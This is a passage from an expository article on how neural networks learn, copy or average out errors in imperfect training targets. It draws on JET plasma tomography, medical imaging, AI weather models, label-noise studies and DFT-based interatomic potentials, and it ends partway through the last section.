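# Training neural networks on imperfect reconstructions: how errors in the targets are learned, detected and corrected

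## Networks trained to reproduce another method's reconstructions

The standard way to train a neural network is supervised learning, in which an optimizer adjusts the network's weights until its output for each input is close to a desired output. In much of science and medicine, nobody knows the desired output exactly. Researchers then train the network to reproduce the output of another procedure, such as an image-reconstruction algorithm, a simulation or a person's judgement, usually because the network is faster or cheaper to run. But the procedure makes errors, and a network that reproduces its output closely will also reproduce many of those errors.

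The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment in England, was a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Physicists at JET wanted images of where the plasma was radiating, because impurities such as tungsten from the wall can gather in the core, cool it and bring on a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma. They measured the radiation with bolometers, thin metal foils that warm up as they absorb it. Each bolometer gives one number for all the radiation along its line of sight. Matos, Ferreira and Carvalho (2017), in *Deep learning for plasma tomography using the bolometer system at JET*, trained a network to turn a set of these numbers into an image of the plasma's cross-section.

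### The JET network

The bolometers sat in two cameras, one horizontal and one vertical, with 24 detectors each. In each camera, 16 lines of sight spanned the plasma and 8 pointed at the divertor, the exhaust region at the bottom of the vessel. Four reserve channels brought each reading to 52 numbers, though a few channels were dead or faulty. Principal component analysis, which re-expresses correlated numbers as a smaller set of uncorrelated ones, showed that 50 components held all the variance. The network received these 50 components and had to compute an image of 115 by 196 pixels, or 22,540 values.

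JET's existing method for computing such images was slow. The algorithm searches iteratively for an image that matches the measurements and has no negative pixels. Ferreira, Carvalho and Fernandes (2018) explained in *Full-pulse Tomographic Reconstruction with Deep Neural Networks* that the code available at JET could take more than an hour per image. After noise averaging, the bolometers yielded 200 usable readings per second, so a 30-second pulse required 6,000 images. Computing them would have taken 250 days at an hour each, the slow end of the range, and three weeks even at five minutes each. In practice, JET computed only a few images per pulse. The 2018 network produced all 6,000 in two seconds on one graphics processor.

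Matos and his co-authors gathered 17,765 reconstructions that the slow method had produced from campaigns between September 2011 and December 2015. Operating conditions, calibration and fuel had changed over that period, so they merged only campaigns close in time. They kept four datasets, with 14,289 reconstructions in total, and trained a separate network on each. In each dataset, they used 80% of the images for training, 10% for monitoring progress and 10% for the final test.

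The network runs in the opposite direction to an image classifier. Two fully connected layers of 7,500 nodes expand the 50 inputs, the result becomes 20 small maps of 15 by 25 values, and three rounds of doubling and convolution enlarge these to 120 by 200, the size of the image plus a margin of zeros. Training minimized the mean absolute error (MAE), the average over all $N$ pixels of the gap between the network's output $f$ and the archived image $t$:

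$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} |f_j - t_j|$$

After 2,000 passes through the data, which took about 17 hours per dataset, the error on the monitoring images had stopped falling and showed no sign of overfitting.

### What the scores measure

Three standard image metrics supplied the test results. Two of them build on the root mean squared error (RMSE), which squares the pixel differences before averaging and so punishes a few large errors more than many small ones:

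$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (f_j - t_j)^2}$$

The normalized version, NRMSE, expresses this relative to the overall brightness of the comparison image. With the normalization in the JET paper it is the Euclidean length of the difference divided by the Euclidean length of the image, $\lVert f - t\rVert / \lVert t\rVert$. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a logarithmic scale in decibels, $10\log_{10}(L^2/\mathrm{RMSE}^2)$, where $L$ is the range between the darkest and brightest values; 37 dB corresponds to an RMSE of about 1.4% of that range. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the local means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ft}$ of the two images:

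$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_f\mu_t + C_1)(2\sigma_{ft} + C_2)}{(\mu_f^2+\mu_t^2+C_1)(\sigma_f^2+\sigma_t^2+C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable where an image is nearly blank, and two identical images score 1.

| Dataset | Reconstructions | Mean SSIM | Worst SSIM | Mean PSNR (dB) | Mean NRMSE | Worst NRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C29 (2012) | 3,238 | 0.978 | 0.901 | 37.1 | 0.033 | 0.090 |
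| C30b + C30c (2012) | 2,845 | 0.969 | 0.926 | 33.8 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| C31 + C32 (2013) | 4,162 | 0.990 | 0.954 | 36.2 | 0.033 | 0.071 |
| C33 (2014) | 4,044 | 0.991 | 0.958 | 41.1 | 0.021 | 0.069 |

These are good scores. Matos and his co-authors read the NRMSE as an error of around 2% to 4% per pixel. This is a fair intuition, but it understates the relative error in the dim parts of the image, because NRMSE measures error against the brightness of the whole image. If the errors are spread evenly, an NRMSE of 0.03 means that a pixel at a tenth of the typical brightness is off by 30% of its own value.

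Later versions of the network did somewhat worse on a harder task. In 2018, a network trained on 24,203 images from five years of operation reached a mean SSIM of 0.957 and an NRMSE of 0.068. Ferreira and colleagues attributed the better 2017 results to smaller and more uniform datasets. In *Deep Learning for Plasma Tomography and Disruption Prediction from Bolometer Data*, Ferreira, Carvalho and Fernandes (2019) trained a network on an archive of 27,894 images, which they split by pulse so that near-duplicates from the same pulse could not appear in both the training and test sets. The network reached an SSIM of 0.936 and a PSNR of 35.4 dB.

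All of these numbers depend on what is used as $t$. In *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2026), the same formulas compare a reconstruction with a ground-truth image, but in the JET tests $t$ was another reconstruction. The 2017 paper warns that measurement noise and the smoothing built into the algorithm can leave artifacts in any tomogram, and that a network with such a low error "will necessarily learn to reproduce those artifacts as well." It treats the problem as beyond its scope because the goal was faithful reproduction. Matos returned to the point with Svensson and colleagues in *Deep learning for Gaussian process tomography model selection* (2020), writing that a network is at most as good as its training data and would learn to reproduce any errors in the existing tomograms.

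### Why fifty numbers do not determine an image

To see where those errors come from, it helps to start with the easy direction. Given the plasma's emission pixel by pixel, anyone can compute what the bolometers should read, because each reading is a weighted sum of the pixels along one line of sight and the geometry fixes the weights. Write $z$ for the object (here the actual emission) and $x$ for the measurements, which are the network's input. Then

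$$x = Az + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise and $A$ is the forward operator, the known map from an object to the measurements it would produce. For JET, $A$ is a table with about 50 rows and 22,540 columns. Going the other way, from $x$ back to $z$, is an inverse problem.

This one has no unique answer. Take an image of only four pixels and two noiseless cameras, one measuring the total of each row and the other the total of each column, and consider three candidate images:

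$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row and every column adds up to 4 in all three, so the cameras record the same measurements for each. Any two of them differ by a multiple of the pattern with +1 on one diagonal and −1 on the other, which adds zero to every row and column total. The null space of $A$ consists of all such changes to the object that leave its measurements the same. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes objects in the null space as "invisible" to the imaging system.

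The null space of the toy problem has one dimension, while JET's has roughly 22,490, or somewhat fewer if we exclude the border pixels that are always dark. In *Tomography for Plasma Imaging*, Hamm, Theiler and colleagues (2025) write that a typical fusion diagnostic has about 100 measurements, compared with 100,000 to a million views in medical and industrial tomography. Noise makes reconstruction harder still, because small changes in the readings can produce large changes in the image.

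Something besides the data therefore has to choose among the images that fit, and that is the job of regularization. Most methods solve some version of

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \lVert x - Az\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

The first term measures the misfit to the readings. The second penalizes images that the designer considers implausible, usually rough ones, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. In the toy problem, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels selects the uniform image of 2s. A ban on negative values, like the one in JET's algorithm, would rule out the third image but would not decide between the other two. Fusion researchers often use the magnetic field as well, penalizing roughness along the magnetic surfaces more than across them, because heat and particles spread much more easily along the surfaces. This assumption is sensible, but it largely determines the image wherever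 the bolometers supply little information.

### Ground truth, target and target error

Suppose the first of the three toy images is the real one, with two bright spots on the diagonal. That is the ground truth. The smoothing algorithm returns the uniform image, and a network trained on the algorithm's output gets the uniform image as its target. The target error is the target minus the ground truth:

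$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

This error lies entirely in the null space, so checking the image against the readings cannot reveal it. A network that outputs the uniform image has an NRMSE of 0 against its target but 0.71 against the ground truth, so the low figures in the JET table are weak evidence that the images are correct.

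For a common class of methods one can write the target error down in general. If the penalty is quadratic, $R(z)=\lVert Gz\rVert^2$ with $G$ measuring roughness, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives $\hat z = Mx$, where $M = (A^{T}A + \lambda G^{T}G)^{-1}A^{T}$. Every pixel is a fixed weighted sum of the readings. Hamm, Theiler and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time tomography-based Bayesian inference from TCV bolometry data*, use this fact to compute radiated power during a pulse without any training. Taking $\hat z$ as the target and substituting the forward model gives

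$$\hat z - z = (MA - I)\,z + M\varepsilon$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. The first term is what the smoothing does to the object, including everything it fills in or leaves out in the null space. The second is measurement noise carried through into the image. They are the two causes of artifacts that the 2017 paper named.

JET's algorithm is not exactly linear, because it forbids negative pixels, but a linear map approximates it fairly well. In *Deep Learning for the Analysis of Disruption Precursors based on Plasma Tomography*, Ferreira, Carvalho and colleagues (2020) replaced the deep network with a single layer that computes each pixel as a weighted sum of 48 readings. Its mean absolute error was about 0.015 megawatts per cubic metre, against 0.010 for the deep network on a different dataset. A single table of learned weights can therefore reproduce much of what the reference method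 does, including its smoothing. The same group chose their roughly 10,000 training images carefully to avoid noticeable artifacts. Such screening is worth doing, but it catches only visible errors, so it would miss the uniform toy image, which looks clean.

An artifact is structure in a reconstruction that is not in the object. It can come from noise, missing data or the reconstruction method itself. Murari (2022) reports in *Dealing with artefacts in JET iterative bolometric tomography using masks* that artifacts often affect bolometer reconstructions at JET and carry over into quantities that physicists derive from the images, such as the balance between the power entering and leaving the plasma.

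One source of error was the layout of the machine. The two cameras sat in different segments of the ring, so combining their readings into one cross-section assumes that the plasma radiates equally all the way round. Gas injected near the horizontal camera breaks that assumption. Peluso, Murari and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of JET bolometric maximum likelihood tomography for local gas puffing*, demonstrated the effect on a phantom, a simulated or manufactured object whose ground truth is known. Their algorithm recovered the phantom properly from consistent readings. When they imitated the gas by multiplying only the horizontal camera's readings by a constant, the algorithm produced a wrong image as it fitted the two cameras' conflicting readings. Unlike the toy error, this one could be detected, because the readings computed back from the wrong image no longer matched the measured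 ones. Their algorithm differs from the one that produced the network's training images, but both assume the same symmetry, so archived images from pulses with strong gas injection near that camera may well contain similar errors.

The 2017 paper includes one small test against ground truth, done before turning to the archive. The network was trained on randomly generated phantoms with exactly calculated readings and reproduced them with an average error per pixel below 2%, so the architecture can evidently learn an inversion when the targets are right. Hamm, Haouchat and Theiler (2026), in *Diffusion Priors for Plasma Tomography*, train on realistic phantoms to avoid inheriting the regularization of older reconstructions.

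### The same arrangement elsewhere

Imperfect targets are common, though fusion is an extreme case because it has so few measurements. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), networks learn to produce a full-quality image from a shortened scan, with an image from a complete scan as the target. Complete scans also contain scanner noise, which *Noisy MRI Reconstruction via MAP Estimation with an Implicit Deep-Denoiser Prior* (2025) accounts for in its tests, and they are valid references only if the patient lay still. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviewed 263 studies, of which 69 relied on a complete scan alone. In X-ray imaging, including computed tomography (CT), the "ground truth" often comes from a higher radiation dose, but Tachella and Davies (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* that a longer or stronger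 exposure can itself change the imaging process.

Outside imaging, chemists train networks on energies from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that computes the energy of a molecule or material from its electron density and approximates how the electrons interact. Weather forecasters train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that combines decades of observations with a forecast model to produce an hourly record of the global atmosphere. For image classifiers and language models, the reference method is often a person who assigns a label or picks the better of two answers. People make some mistakes at random and others in the same direction every time.

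## What the training loss makes the network output

Training adjusts a network's weights to make the loss small, so the loss determines how errors in the targets affect the network's output. For the two most common losses, squared and absolute error, one can derive the output that minimizes the expected loss without knowing the architecture. Real networks only approximate this output because their training data and capacity are limited.

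### Squared error and the conditional mean

For a single pixel, let $y$ be the ground truth (one entry of the object $z$), $t$ the target and $e$ the target error, so that $t = y + e$. The network receives the measurements $x$ and outputs a number $f(x)$. Training on squared error adjusts $f$ to minimize the average of $(f(x)-t)^2$.

Suppose the same input $x$ turns up many times with different targets. The network has to give one output, $c$, for all of them. Write $m = E[t\mid x]$ for the average of those targets, known as the conditional mean. Splitting $c-t$ into $(c-m)+(m-t)$ and squaring gives

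$$E[(c-t)^2\mid x] = (c-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t\mid x)$$

The cross term vanishes because $m-t$ averages to zero. The variance measures how widely the targets scatter around their average and doesn't depend on $c$, so the best output is $c=m$. The same argument works for every input and every pixel because squared error adds up over them. In practice, an exact input rarely repeats, so the network averages the targets of similar inputs.

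If the targets are the ground truth, the best output is $E[y\mid x]$, the case that Tachella and Davies treat. With imperfect targets, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$f^*(x) = E[t\mid x] = E[y\mid x] + E[e\mid x] = E[y\mid x] + b(x)$$

The network learns to output the best estimate of the truth plus the systematic error $b(x)$, which is the average target error among cases with that input. The random error, $e-b(x)$, averages to zero, so it does not appear in the output. If the truth is 10 and the targets for one input are 11, 12 and 13, the network outputs their average, 12, which includes a bias of 2.

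A network can learn errors in its targets even when those errors average to zero over the whole dataset. A reference method that reads 1 too high for bright plasmas and 1 too low for dim ones may have no overall bias, but the network can tell bright from dim by its input and will learn both errors.

### Absolute error and the conditional median

The JET networks minimized absolute error instead. A small increase in the output $c$ raises $|c-t|$ for every target $t$ below $c$ and lowers it for every target above. The two effects balance when half the targets lie on each side, so the best output is the conditional median.

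For symmetric errors the mean and median agree. For skewed errors they do not, and either loss can come out ahead. In these examples the truth is always 10:

| Target errors for one input | Output with squared error | Output with absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 or +1, equally often | 10 | 10 |
| 0 in 90% of cases, +5 in 10% | 10.5 | 10 |
| −1 in 80% of cases, +4 in 20% | 10 | 9 |

Absolute error does better when most targets are right and a few are badly wrong. It does worse when the errors average to zero but most of them have the same sign. Medians also don't generally add the way means do, so the median target may differ from the median true value plus the median error.

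Skew can also come from a nonlinear conversion of the data. A CT scanner counts X-ray photons, and reconstruction methods convert the counts to attenuation by taking a negative logarithm. Noise that averages to zero in the counts no longer averages to zero after the logarithm. For a count with mean $\mu$ and Poisson noise, the average attenuation is too high by roughly $1/(2\mu)$, so cutting the dose to a tenth makes this error ten times larger.

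Kosomaa, Laine and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Simulator-Based Self-Supervision for Learned 3D Tomography Reconstruction* by training a CT network on noisy X-ray images as targets. They computed the squared error either on photon counts or on their logarithms. With full-dose targets, the choice made no significant difference. With low-dose targets, the network trained on logarithms overestimated the attenuation, and its PSNR was 3.32 dB lower (an RMSE about 47% larger). Someone with noisy targets should therefore compute a squared-error loss in the units in which the noise averages to zero.

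### Targets computed from the network's own input

At JET, the target came from the same bolometer readings $x$ that the network received. If we ignore for now any other information the reference algorithm $g$ used, the target is $t=g(x)$. The same readings then always give the same image, so the mean and median of the targets for a given input are both $g(x)$, and both losses lead the network to output $g(x)$.

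The network's error against the truth is then $g(x)-y$, which is the whole target error. Its systematic part is $b(x)=g(x)-E[y\mid x]$. The remainder, $E[y\mid x]-y$, arises because the readings don't fully determine the state of the plasma, so no method that uses only the readings could remove it.

Artifacts caused by measurement noise don't average out in training, even though the noise is random, because the network's input contains the same noise. If one bolometer reads too high and the algorithm turns that into a bright streak, the network receives the same high reading and can predict the streak. Averaging would require the same readings to be paired with targets containing different noise, but a deterministic algorithm always produces the same target from the same readings. More training data only brings the network closer to $g(x)$, which includes the streaks.

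An example with a single number shows how much this matters. Let $y$ be the deviation of the emission from its average, with a Gaussian distribution of variance 1, and let the reading be $x=y+\varepsilon$, where the noise is also Gaussian with variance 1. If the reference method reports $x$, the network learns to output $x$, and its mean squared error against the truth is 1. If the target is instead a second reading with independent noise, the network learns to output the conditional mean, $x/2$, and its error falls to 0.5, although the targets are as noisy as before. Noise2Noise, a method for training on noisy pairs, uses this principle.

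A network can be more accurate than its training targets. In the example with two readings, its squared error is half that of the targets. The JET researchers take a network to be at most as good as its training data, as Ferreira and colleagues already did in 2018. That view is sensible where target and input share their noise.

Kosomaa and colleagues tested what happens when the inputs and targets share noise. In each training step, their network reconstructs a volume from about 7,000 X-ray images. A simulator then computes how 12 other images of the same patient should look, and the loss compares these with the real ones. The input normally excludes those 12 images. When the researchers included them, using simulated full-dose scans, the network passed the noise through to its reconstructions and image quality fell markedly. They show this with example images and report no score, but the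 comparison is clean because only the overlap between inputs and targets changed.

The same problem appeared in their real data, 47 chest scans from the Mayo Clinic. Each scan's low-dose version had been made by adding noise to the full-dose measurements, so both versions contained the full-dose noise. A network trained to turn low-dose reconstructions into full-dose ones left some of that noise in place, particularly in soft tissue. It did better on simulated scans in which the two doses had independent noise, but those scans were also easier to reconstruct, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test. The result is still a reason to check whether artificially degraded training inputs contain the target's own noise.

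### Smoothing copied from the targets

Regularization causes equally predictable errors in the targets, which the network learns to copy. Suppose a one-dimensional object has a single Gaussian peak with height 1 and a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and the reference method blurs it with a Gaussian of the same standard deviation and total weight 1. When one Gaussian blurs another, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the blurred peak has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}=2.83$ pixels. The area under the peak stays the same, so its height falls to $2/2.83=0.71$.

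A network that reproduces its targets perfectly outputs this lower, wider peak. The peak is 0.29 too low at the centre, and about 4 pixels from the centre it is 0.25 when the true value is 0.125. A network that output the correct peak would have a higher training loss, because its output would differ from the target.

The damage depends on the size of the feature. The same blur does this to peaks of height 1:

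| True width (pixels) | Width in the target | Height in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10.20 | 0.98 |

Broad features are almost unchanged, while a narrow one loses more than half its height. A physicist who reads peak emission from such images would underestimate it most for small, intense sources.

At JET, the copied smoothing is visible in the weights of a single-layer model like the one from 2020. In *Regularization extraction for real-time plasma tomography at JET*, Ferreira, Carvalho and colleagues fitted such a matrix of weights to 800 screened reconstructions. Each column of the matrix shows where one detector's reading contributes to the image. A detector measures radiation only along a straight line, but the paper shows one whose reading contributes along a curve resembling a magnetic surface. The model received neither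 the magnetic field nor any instruction about smoothing. It learned the pattern from the reconstructions, which the reference algorithm smooths along magnetic surfaces.

### Information that only the algorithm had

The algorithm used information beyond the bolometer readings, none of which the network received. Ingesson (2000), in *The Mathematics of some Tomography Algorithms used at JET*, describes it as finding the smoothest image whose misfit to the readings equals the estimated noise. Which image counts as smoothest depends on the position of the magnetic surfaces and on adjustable coefficients for smoothing along and across them. In special cases, the user can also limit the emission at chosen points to prevent artifacts there.

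Call the extra information $s$, so that $t=g(x,s)$. With squared error, the network now learns

$$E[t\mid x] = \sum_s P(s\mid x)\,g(x,s)$$

which is the average of the images that the algorithm would produce under the settings that tend to accompany those readings. If operators always choose the same setting for a type of plasma that is recognizable from the readings, the network can still reproduce its effect. If they choose differently for similar plasmas, it cannot, and part of the target error becomes random.

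If half the archive used a blur of width 1 and the other half a blur of width 2, the targets for the earlier peak of width 2 have heights of 0.89 and 0.71, and a network trained on squared error outputs their mean, 0.80. If the split is 60–40 and the network is trained on absolute error, it outputs the more common height. In both cases training removes the disagreement between the settings, but hidden settings help only to the extent that their errors cancel. Here every target is too low, so the output is too low as well.

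The fitted JET matrix is an extreme case, because its weights are the same for every plasma. The algorithm could follow the magnetic surfaces as they moved between pulses, but the matrix has to use one compromise pattern for all of them.

### Smoothing that comes from the loss

A network can also produce blurred output when its targets are perfectly sharp. Recall the four-pixel images, and suppose that the readings are the same in two equally common situations, with the bright spots on one diagonal or on the other:

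$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a network is trained on these images as exact ground truth. The conditional mean is the uniform image of 2s, which the smoothing algorithm also returned earlier, although no target here is smooth. If the network outputs this image, every pixel is off by 2, for a mean squared error of 4. If it outputs one of the sharp images, the error is 0 half the time and 16 the other half, an average of 8. The uniform image therefore has the lower average error, even though it never occurs in reality.

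With absolute error, any pixel value between 0 and 4 gives the same average loss when the two diagonals are equally common. If one diagonal is more common, the loss is lowest at the median, which is a sharp image of that diagonal. This image is completely wrong whenever the other diagonal occurs.

Weather forecasting offers the clearest large-scale evidence, because small weather features become unpredictable within days. Researchers split a forecast map into waves and compare the energy, or squared amplitude, at each wavelength with that in ERA5. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* that the real atmosphere's energy at each scale equals the energy of the conditional mean plus the variance that cannot be predicted from the starting conditions. The ideal squared-error forecast is the conditional mean, so its energy is too low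 by the amount of that variance.

The study ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates spread over the four seasons. It classes seven of them as trained with squared error. After one day, the forecasts generally had about the right energy down to fairly small scales. By day 5, the seven had lost more than half the energy at wavelengths below about 500 km, and by day 15 the loss had spread to wavelengths of about 1,300 km. Three models trained to represent a range of possible outcomes kept their fine-scale energy, though one of them, Atlas, had too much. ERA5 was both the main training target and the reference the forecasts were compared with, so overly smooth targets cannot explain the missing detail.

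The pattern fits the theory, but the ten models also differ in data, architecture and training procedure, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the seven, FuXi and FengWu, had severe drifts in total kinetic energy, which suggests an additional fault. The theorem applies to a forecast trained for a particular lead time, but many of these models reach day 15 by repeatedly feeding their own output back in.

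A shorter forecast reduces that last problem. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) compares wind forecasts one day ahead. At the finest scale, two deterministic models, Stormer and ArchesWeather, had 24% and 47% of the reference energy. ArchesGen, which adds randomly sampled detail to a deterministic forecast, had 96%, and the paper's own probabilistic model had 97%.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Subich and colleagues, cited by Garg and colleagues, that changed the GraphCast model's loss but kept its architecture and data the same. The finest scale that the forecasts realistically resolved improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

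The algebra behind that loss is short. Within one band of wavelengths, let $a$ and $b$ be the amplitudes of the forecast and the target, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The squared error is

$$a^2+b^2-2\rho ab = (a-b)^2 + 2ab(1-\rho)$$

For a fixed positive correlation $\rho$, the squared error is smallest when the forecast amplitude $a$ equals $\rho b$, where $b$ is the true amplitude. A forecast whose detail correlates at 0.7 with reality therefore has the lowest error at 70% of the true amplitude, or about half the energy. Damping the detail reduces the error because a smaller $a$ shrinks the penalty for misplaced detail, $2ab(1-\rho)$. Subich and colleagues replaced $ab$ in that penalty with the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$. Damping then no longer reduces the penalty, and the minimum moves to $a=b$.

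In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to wavelets, which separate an image by location as well as scale. They trained three versions of one architecture to forecast British weather on a 1.5 km grid, one with squared error, one with a loss based on ordinary waves, and one with their wavelet loss. In forecasts for 2023, the wavelet version reproduced the energy at each scale substantially better than the squared-error version, but the squared-error version generally had a slightly lower RMSE at individual weather stations, most clearly for rain. The wavelet version's higher RMSE is consistent with the algebra. In a band where the correlation is 0.7, restoring the full amplitude raises the squared error from $0.51b^2$ to $0.60b^2$.

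These results suggest that comparing the fine-scale energy of a network's outputs with that of held-out targets can help explain why its images are smooth. If the outputs have less, the loss may be averaging over uncertain answers, or the network may not have learned the fine detail. If the two match but both are smoother than the real object, the smoothing came from the targets. At JET, the readings largely determine the target, which leaves little for the loss to average over, so most of the smoothness probably comes from the reference algorithm.

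Both kinds can occur together. In *A Bias-Reducing Loss Function for CT Image Denoising*, Nagare, Melnyk and colleagues tried to reduce the blur that squared error causes. They added two independent samples of noise to each clean image, ran both noisy versions through the network, mixed the outputs 75 to 25 and compared the mixtures with the clean image. Mixing cancels some of the leftover noise but none of the blur that both outputs share, so blur makes up more of the loss. On a low-dose scan, the new network recovered vessels and a lung fissure that the squared-error version had lost, but it left slightly more noise. However, the "clean" images came from a commercial deep-learning reconstruction. If that reconstruction had smoothed away a small vessel, the new loss would have trained the network to leave it out too.

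## When a network copies the errors in its targets and when it averages them out

With unlimited data and enough flexibility, a network trained on squared error outputs the conditional mean of its targets. Real networks are trained on limited data, usually with one target per input, and they fit some functions more easily than others. They can therefore copy random errors that the ideal network would average out, and miss systematic errors that it would learn.

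### How much of an error a fitted model copies

Linear regression shows both effects exactly. Suppose a model computes its output as a weighted sum of $p$ features of the input, and least squares sets the weights from $n$ training examples. With the list of targets written as $t = y + e$, as before, the model's outputs for the training inputs are

$$f = Ht = Hy + He, \qquad H = X(X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}$$

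where $X$ is the table of features, with one row per example. The term $He$ is the part of the target error that the model copies.

If the error is a weighted sum of the features, then $He = e$, so the model copies all of it, however much data there is. If the errors are independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the copied part has an average variance of $\sigma^2 p/n$. A model with 100 weights keeps 1% of the noise variance when trained on 10,000 examples and half when trained on 200. With 100 examples, it reproduces every target exactly, including the noise.

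Many real errors fall between systematic error and noise. An error can be systematic, in that it depends entirely on the input, but change so abruptly from one input to the next that the network cannot fit it. The network then averages most of it away, as it would with noise. The JET reconstructions, by contrast, are nearly linear in the bolometer readings, so a network copies their errors easily.

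Neural networks show the same contrast between random and consistent errors as linear regression does. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, trained four networks to outline brain tumours on MRI slices and altered only the training outlines. They measured performance with the Dice score, which rates the overlap of two outlines from 0 to 1. Random warping lowered the score by only 4% to 6%, even when the warps were unrealistically large. Shifting every outline by the same 5 pixels lowered it by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift lowered it by about 53% in three of the networks and 27% in the fourth.

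The random warps were easier to average out than most real errors, because the researchers drew a new warp each time a slice came up in training. In an archive, each input usually comes with one fixed error. Vorontsov and Kadoury also tested a fixed error by giving some slices outlines that belonged to other slices. This did far more damage than removing those slices from the training set. Swapped outlines pull the average target towards a typical tumour, and a network can also memorize them.

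### Memorization and early stopping

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained several large, standard networks on an image dataset with random labels. The networks fitted the labels easily, but their test error was no better than chance. The same architectures generalize well when trained on correct labels, so the number of weights does not by itself determine whether a network learns a rule or memorizes examples.

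The JET network also had the capacity to memorize, since its two fully connected layers together had more than 56 million weights and the largest dataset supplied about 3,300 training images. But it showed no sign of overfitting, probably because the readings determine most of the target and leave little random error to memorize.

Whether a network copies the errors in its targets also depends on how long it trains. As *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts, Arpit and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks tend to fit simple patterns shared by many examples first and noisy labels later. Early stopping therefore ends training before the network has fitted the noise.

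The order is easy to derive for a kernel model, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. Let the matrix $K$ hold the similarities between all pairs of training inputs. If training reduces the squared error by gradient descent in very small steps, starting from zero, the outputs after time $\tau$ are

$$f_\tau = (I - e^{-\tau K})\,t$$

Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern across the training examples. After training time $\tau$, the model has fitted a share $1-e^{-\kappa\tau}$ of that pattern, where $\kappa$ is its eigenvalue. Patterns that vary smoothly between similar inputs have larger eigenvalues than patterns that jump from example to example. At $\tau=5$, the model has fitted 99% of a smooth pattern with $\kappa=1$ and 5% of a jumpy one with $\kappa=0.01$. By $\tau=500$, it has fitted at least 99% of both.

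Early stopping removes little of a smooth systematic error, because the network learns the error as quickly as it learns the truth. Held-out data do not reveal the problem either, because their targets contain the same systematic error, and the held-out error keeps falling as the network learns it. Random errors in the held-out targets, by contrast, add roughly the same constant to the squared error throughout training, so its minimum still shows when to stop.

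Later work has found exceptions to the usual order. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic memorized the wrong labels before they fitted the correct ones when each training step used the whole dataset. A small network trained on handwritten digits showed a similar order. The paper's explanation is that each wrong label can pull harder on the weights than each correct one.

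Memorizing noise may not always do harm. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled pictures and 1,400 pictures of cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. As expected, small and shallow networks eventually became less accurate on new pictures of cats and dogs as they memorized the cars. Large, deep convolutional networks reached their best accuracy after they had memorized every car, and their accuracy hardly declined afterwards. The result also held when the random labels were on pictures of cats and dogs instead of cars.

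Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not know why deep networks behave this way, but they solved a kernel model that can do the same. In their model, the similarity matrix is approximately

$$K \approx \mu_1^2\, C + \mu_\star^2\, I$$

The first term links different examples and carries the shared rule. The second links each example only to itself, so the model can use it to fit a wrong label while barely changing its predictions on other inputs. In the formulas, the fully trained model predicts on new inputs as if it had been fitted with a penalty on large weights, of strength $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$. Early stopping helps if this built-in penalty is too weak. If it is too strong, the model improves throughout training but learns less of the rule than it could have. At the right strength, the fully trained model does better than any version stopped early.

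A network can also memorize random labels in its last layers and still learn useful image features in its earlier ones. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) showed this in networks trained on completely random labels with data augmentation, meaning randomly altered copies of each image.

These results all come from classification, where a small distortion in the output rarely changes the chosen class, but in a reconstruction every distortion adds to the error. Someone training a reconstruction network on noisy targets should therefore monitor the held-out error rather than assume that a large network can safely train to the end.

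### Energies and forces from imprecise calculations

Quantum chemistry allows a more direct test, because researchers can choose how precisely to compute the targets. In *Application-specific Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Baghishov, Janssen and colleagues (2025) computed the energies and forces of 20,000 arrangements of beryllium atoms at six levels of DFT precision. The levels differ in the number of plane waves that represent the electrons and in the spacing of the k-points, a grid over the electrons' possible momenta. Level 1 took about 8 seconds per arrangement and level 6 took about 1,000.

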